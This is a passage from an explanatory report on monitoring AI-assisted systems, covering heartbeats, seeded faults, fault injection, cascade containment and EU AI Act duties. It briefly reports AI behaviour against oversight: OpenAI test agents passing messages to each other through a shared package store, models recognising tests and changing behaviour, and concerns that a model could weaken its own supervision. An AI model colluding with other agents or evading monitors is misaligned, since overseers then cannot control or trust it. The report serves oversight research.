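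These early-warning signals are known for false positives, because variance also rises when the incoming work becomes less regular. A large shock can also push a system past its tipping point without warning. Detecting a rise in variance also takes many readings. If the readings were independent, the insurer would need about 150 from before the change and 150 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 59% rise at the usual 5% significance level. Because each week's backlog resembles the last, it would need closer to 1,100 on each side of the change, or about 21 years of weekly readings before it and 21 years after.

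## Testing the monitors and interrupting a cascade

When a monitor raises no alarms, either the system is healthy or the monitor has stopped working. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators could not tell that their alarm program had frozen, and they took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was healthy. Engineers can test whether a monitor is working by checking that it is running, giving it faults to detect, or comparing its findings with another monitor's.

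### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a signal that a monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A separate program, the watchdog, raises an alarm when the signals stop. If the Ohio alarm software had sent a heartbeat every minute, a watchdog could have warned the operators within a few minutes. It took them 88 minutes to find out.

But the heartbeat signal has to come from the component that raises the alarms. After FirstEnergy's IT staff restarted a server, they saw every expected process running, but the alarms were still frozen. A better heartbeat sends a harmless test event along the whole path to the person who should respond. The insurer could submit a test claim above the policy limit every hour and page an engineer if nothing blocked it.

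A monitor can run on time and still test nothing. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes eight weeks of failures in a personal-assistant system built on AI agents. A text-processing fault stopped one of its monitoring scripts for seven days. Another 67 checks ran for months but executed empty strings instead of their tests. A heartbeat would have revealed the stopped script but not the empty checks, because those were still running. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each monitor raises its alarm.

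### Seeded faults

Adding known faults to the normal work can help keep human reviewers attentive and also measures how well any monitor performs. If the insurer plants 100 wrong decisions and its checker catches 80, the detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 87%. Auditors would have to examine about 5,000 decisions to find 100 natural errors at an error rate of 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the checker's rate from 80% to 70%, the insurer would need to plant about 290 wrong decisions before the fall and 290 after it. The insurer also has to remove every planted decision afterwards, so that no customer receives one and the checker never learns from one.

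Planting faults measures a monitor's performance accurately only if the planted faults resemble real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on reviewing code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, which a program had made by altering a single operator. A company that tested its reviewers with the artificial bugs would have underestimated their miss rate on real bugs by a factor of three. The real bugs came from code that a language model had written, and such code tends to look right.

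Seeding copies of errors that once got past the checks would be more realistic, but it would leave out kinds of error that nobody has ever found.

A fair test also includes correct cases. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs in Mahmud's main test, but it rejected 58.8% of the correct designs. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a test containing only faults. Checking the reviewer's reasons also helps, since Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the actual defect in only 41%.

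The labels in a test set can also be wrong. Mahmud found that six of the original 120 "buggy" designs worked correctly and had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulator. Those six made up half of the bugs the models appeared to have missed.

### Fault injection

Seeding gives a monitor a faulty case, whereas fault injection breaks part of the system itself so that engineers can see how the rest responds. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering, the practice of injecting faults into live systems, to a set of Netflix tools called the Simian Army. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), fault injection became a standard test of resilience because engineers can control the failure and repeat it.

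The insurer could test its monitors by making its policy database return last year's policies for an hour. It would learn which check caught the error, how far the wrong data spread, whether the alert reached the right person and what that person did. OpenAI's alert of June 27 would have passed such a test on detection but failed it on the response.

Injecting faults into a live system can harm customers, so it is safer to start with a copy or a small share of traffic. It is also safer to have the fault remove itself at a set time than to rely on someone remembering to remove it. On the day of the 2003 blackout, a Midwest ISO analyst switched off a trigger and went to lunch without switching it back on.

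Both methods cover only the failures that somebody thought to try. Wu's system had 4,286 software tests and 827 checks on its configuration and behaviour, yet it had 22 incidents in which every automated indicator looked normal. People discovered about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the configuration and behaviour checks had prevented none of them, though they could block 87% from recurring.

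The figure of zero is weaker evidence against the checks than it seems, because Wu counted only incidents that reached the live system and went through a period with no automated warning. This excluded any failure that the checks stopped in time. The data also come from one system with one human operator, who classified the failures together with an AI assistant.

### Estimating what two monitors both missed

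Engineers can estimate the number of unseen faults without planting any. Suppose one monitor finds 40 faults in a batch of work and another, working separately, finds 30, with 20 in common. The second monitor caught 20 of the first one's 40, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If its 30 findings are half of all the faults, there are 60. Together the two monitors found 40 + 30 − 20, or 50 different faults, so about 10 remain unseen. In general,

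estimated total = (faults found by A × faults found by B) / faults found by both

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces its use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 review sessions without knowing the true number of defects. It also gives a version that is more accurate for small numbers, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. That version gives an estimated total of 59.5 here, but the number of unseen faults could plausibly be anything from almost none to 20.

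The formula assumes that the monitors miss faults independently. If they share blind spots, the estimate is too low, sometimes far too low. In the example where the insurer's checker and reviewer tended to miss the same errors, the checker caught 160 of 200, the reviewer caught 150, and both caught 140. The formula gives 160 × 150 / 140, or about 171 errors. Together they found 170, so the estimate leaves only one or two undetected, when the actual number is 30.

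False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If six of the second monitor's 30 findings were not real faults, removing them would lower the estimated total from 60 to 48, so someone has to verify the findings before counting them. Monitors that specialise in different faults also make the estimate too high, because their findings overlap less than they would by chance. Two AI models usually make overlapping errors, so their estimate is best treated as a minimum. The estimate is a good reason to look for more faults when it is high, but poor evidence that few are left when it is low.

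### Where monitoring the monitors can stop

A watchdog can fail, and so can a second watchdog that monitors it, so adding more levels soon adds little protection. Suppose the checker and each watchdog are down 1% of the time, and 10% of those failures have a shared cause, such as a network fault, that disables all of them. The chance that the checker and one watchdog are both down is about 1 in 930. With a second watchdog, the chance that all three are down is still about 1 in 1,000, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. The money would be better spent on running the first watchdog on a separate network.

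A simple rule can be a sensible place to stop, because people can test it thoroughly and see why it fails. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) describes a test in which fixed rules caught all 27 planted defects without a false alarm, while a general AI reviewer caught 11. The comparison favoured the rules, because many of the defects were in computer code or reference files that a reviewer reading the prose could hardly see. The AI caught 3 of 17 defects in the three categories where this was the main problem, and 8 of 10 in the others. Fixed rules work very well on faults that somebody can specify in advance, but they would not recognise a new type of insurance fraud.

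The most useful simple rule is to treat silence as an alarm. If the insurer's payments continue only while the watchdog keeps sending an "all clear", they stop when the watchdog fails, and somebody soon complains. People then discover the failure without needing another watchdog. The drawback is that payments will occasionally stop when nothing is wrong except the watchdog.

Checks are harder to keep independent when AI systems help build them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns of a circular dependence if AI systems write the code, monitors and logging tools that later oversee AI. A faulty model could then weaken its own supervision. The reviewers argue that Google DeepMind's safety case assumed effective human oversight without demonstrating it.

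Outside auditors did not build the monitors and don't depend on their success. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses assessors who work inside a developer, test its live monitoring and read a sample of the sessions that the monitors flagged. Flagged sessions reveal false alarms, but assessors also need unflagged sessions or planted faults to find what the monitors missed. Auditors can also share the company's blind spots, as METR's investigators did when they read OpenAI's transcripts with the help of a model that had taken part in the attack.

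### The UK study of how oversight may erode

A monitor can also lose the signal it relies on. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight*, a study of this risk. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They considered five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activity, the form in which it stores memories, and training that encourages it to be honest. For each, they asked what current methods depend on and how that might disappear.

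They identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and rated how likely and serious each was in the period before AI fully automates AI research. "Likely", for example, meant a 55–75% chance.

According to Taylor's longer summary, written reasoning is currently the most informative source, but it is under significant pressure. Watching a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight but is not enough by itself. Models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, which undermines audits. Methods that read a model's internal activity are promising but immature, and most training for honesty is at an early stage.

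The Institute's overview, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems. But it warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties these techniques depend on, so monitors could become less effective without anyone noticing.

The experts disagreed on several points that affect how worried a developer should be:

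- Future models might reason entirely in their internal state, without readable text. If such designs take over, developers lose one of their strongest sources of evidence.
- Some safeguards block, undo or regenerate suspicious actions. If these are enough to prevent harm, developers need less proof beforehand that a model has good aims.
- Researchers set up tempting situations, called honeypots, to see whether a model misbehaves. It is unclear how much a good result means when the model may know that it is in a test.
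- Training might make a model honest in general, or only in situations that resemble the training.

These are forecasts and judgements, not measurements. Taylor and colleagues argue that erosion is likely because there are many pathways to it, even though each one is uncertain. Twenty independent pathways with a 10% chance each would give an 88% chance of at least one failure. But the pathways are probably related, and one failure may not matter much if other sources survive. Taylor's most useful suggestion may therefore be to study which monitoring methods tend to fail together.

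Some evidence since May supports the concern about written reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites findings that OpenAI's Astra model is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning and better at controlling what it writes. The paper also cites a METR test in which access to a model's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. A monitor that lost this access could therefore miss almost half of cases instead of a fifth.

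### How to stop a failure from spreading

Engineers can also prevent a recursive cascade by reducing the number of new faults each undetected fault causes. In the recursive model, where each undetected fault causes b more in a week, a system with b at 0.5 has to catch more than a third of its faults to stay stable. If engineers halve b to 0.25, it has to catch more than a fifth. The backlog of the system that caught 30% of its faults would then settle at 56 instead of growing without limit, even with the same monitors.

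Circuit breakers and isolation both lower b. A circuit breaker counts a component's recent failures and cuts it off when there are too many, so that other components receive a safe fallback answer instead of waiting or working from bad data. Isolation gives each component its own memory, credentials and share of computing power. OpenAI's sandboxes were isolated in most respects, but all of them could reach one package store, and the agents used it to leave messages for each other.

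A quality gate checks the output of one component before the next can use it, which catches faults before they multiply. Rollback returns the system to an earlier version and can remove many faults at once, but it has to include data as well as software. If the insurer restores last month's model but keeps this month's mislabelled claims, the next round of tuning will bring the fault back.

A payment has to be checked before an agent makes it, because it can't be undone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deleted records and sent messages as examples of irreversible actions. It recommends stronger real-time checks when an agent's actions are irreversible, the stakes are high, or the agent has a wide choice of tools and a lasting memory.

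A pause rule sets in advance what happens while people are still investigating an alert. Under OpenAI's new rule, for instance, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The time limit matters most when a failure is growing. If ten records are wrong and the number doubles every hour, 14 will be wrong after 30 minutes and about 450 after five and a half hours.

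Someone also needs the authority to stop the system and must be watching it early enough for stopping it to help. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis of how AI laboratories use coding agents internally. The public record includes a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw it. OpenAI said its monitoring covered about 99.9% of this internal coding traffic. However, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring reviewed sessions only after they had ended, which can prevent later failures but is too late to interrupt one in progress.

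### The study of 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy provide the most detailed figures on silent failures and ways to contain them. They studied 150 incidents, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports, all in systems with at least two AI components. Two researchers classified each incident and agreed closely, though only after two rounds of reconciling their differences. The most common failures were in retrieving documents (38 incidents), followed by generating text (31), using tools (29), coordinating components (28) and passing data between them (24).

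The silent failures, 51% of the total, took 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34% of the incidents the failure grew as it spread, and in 22% the output had the right format but the wrong meaning.

Only 11% of the incidents showed more than one of these patterns, so at most about 16 of the 150 were both silent and amplified. A recursive cascade of missed failures would need both patterns. Most of the silent failures in the study apparently did not spread, and most of the cascades were not silent.

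To test remedies, Paul and Nandy built a system with six components, including a document search, a language model and a set of tools. They introduced 23 faults, one for each type of failure they had found, and ran each 100 times with and without each remedy.

| Remedy | Effect in the test system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Faults reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 | Under 2 milliseconds; 30 seconds of fallback answers after each trip |
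| Quality gates | Caught 73% of silent degradation | About 120 milliseconds per request |
| Isolation | Faults affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% | 18% more peak memory |
| Checks on meaning | Caught 81% of errors that had passed format checks | 80–150 milliseconds |
| Strict data types between components | 92% fewer failures in passing data | 5–15 milliseconds per transfer |

Recovery took 8.4 minutes on average with three or more remedies, compared with 28.7 minutes with only unstructured monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this baseline is easy to beat, since many teams already use automatic retries. A repair that is 20 minutes faster also matters little when nobody notices the fault for four days, unless the remedies also shorten detection.

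#### How far the figures carry

The experiments are good evidence that the remedies can work, but the percentages probably don't transfer to other systems. The reported margins of error, such as plus or minus six points on the 73% figure, come from repeating the same faults in the same system. They don't measure how the results would change in a system with 20 components or human reviewers. Paul and Nandy call the results indicative.

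Some of the faults may also have been easy to catch. The gate on document search raised an alarm when the average similarity between a query and the documents found fell below 0.62. In the company incident that resembles this test, similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. A slow decline to 0.65 would not have set off the alarm. The study gives no false-alarm rate for the gates, so a manager can't tell how many good answers they would block.

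The incident percentages are based on 53 company reports and a set of public ones. The company reports came from a few organisations, and outsiders cannot check them. The public reports come mostly from two popular software toolkits. The study also leaves out faults that people fixed without reporting and faults that nobody has discovered yet. Including the undiscovered faults would raise both the share of silent faults and the average detection time.

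Between 45% and 53% of Bajaj's public incidents were silent, depending on how they are counted. This result is similar and comes from different sources, but it too covers only failures that came to light. Silent failures seem to be common among serious AI incidents and to last far longer than crashes. The 34% figure is not the chance that a given fault will spread.

### What extra protection costs

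Adding checks can catch more defects, but it can also raise more false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested AI auditors on programs with defects that a first set of tests had missed. One reading found 10.7% of the defective programs, and eight readings together found 30.0%. If the readings had been independent, eight would have found about 60%. Pooling 20 readings from three model families raised the share to 48.2%, but those readings also flagged 36.0% of the correct programs. At those rates, checking 1,000 programs of which 50 were defective would produce about 24 correct alarms and 342 false ones, and people tire of checking alarms that are mostly false.

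Extra layers also create more places where faults can go unnoticed. The longest silent failures in Wu's system lasted up to 60 days and occurred where components connected, not inside complex components. Wu responded with a standing rule that removing complexity takes priority over adding protection. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it. A long list of safeguards can also create false confidence. At Uber, for example, managers removed some protections while relying on others that were already weak.

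Automatic responses can make a failure worse. The relay that shut down the fourth line in Ohio worked like a circuit breaker, but it responded to an overload as if to a short circuit and helped the blackout spread. In one of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a program kept retrying a request that could never succeed and ran up $2,400 in charges over a weekend. A limit of five attempts would have prevented this.

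Some engineers want AI agents to respond to incidents first and call a person only if they get stuck. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases, but worries that agents will one day meet a problem too complex for them and make it worse with failed repairs. People would then have to untangle both the original fault and the agents' changes. This is a forecast, not a documented case, but there is some evidence that diagnosis is difficult. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), language models that read the activity records of faulty agent systems were often wrong about the type and location of the fault. Newer models may well do better. Until a company has tested its own agent, it can limit the agent to a few reversible actions and have it call a person after a fixed number of attempts.

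### What the EU AI Act requires

Companies decide most of these matters for themselves, but the European Union's AI Act sets two relevant duties for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in employment, education and essential services. One duty applies after a serious incident, and the other for as long as the system is in use. The table follows the current text in the European Commission's *Article 73* and *Article 72*.

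| | Incident reporting (Article 73) | Post-market monitoring (Article 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident that the provider or user learns of | None; the duty is continuous |
| Timing | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| Main tasks | Report, investigate, assess the risk and correct it | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan |

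The reporting deadlines run from when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a silent failure doesn't trigger them. If the insurer's system were high-risk and its daily errors rose slowly from 200 to 400, there might never be a single event serious enough to report. Article 72 is better suited to slow decline, and it also covers interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But it sets no minimum detection rate and does not mention seeded faults or any other test of the monitors, so a provider could collect a lot of data with a monitor that no longer worked.

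Article 73 also affects rollback, because a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could hide the cause of the incident. It would be wise to save a complete copy of the system before restoring an older version.

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date, but they probably have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Union published in July, postponed those definitions and the requirements for high-risk systems without moving Articles 72 and 73. The postponed rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as ones used in hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template,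 is not due until September 2, 2027.

Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a type of system already lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without new obligations as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage a provider from making a major repair, because a significant design change would make all the obligations apply.

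Foo (2025) reported in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission. For high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, reports go to the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems on the EU market, so it would not obviously have applied to the agents that OpenAI was testing internally in July 2026. California's SB 53 comes closer, because it requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and report on them in quarterly summaries. However, Help Net Security notes that no publicly named person at the laboratories is responsible for doing so.
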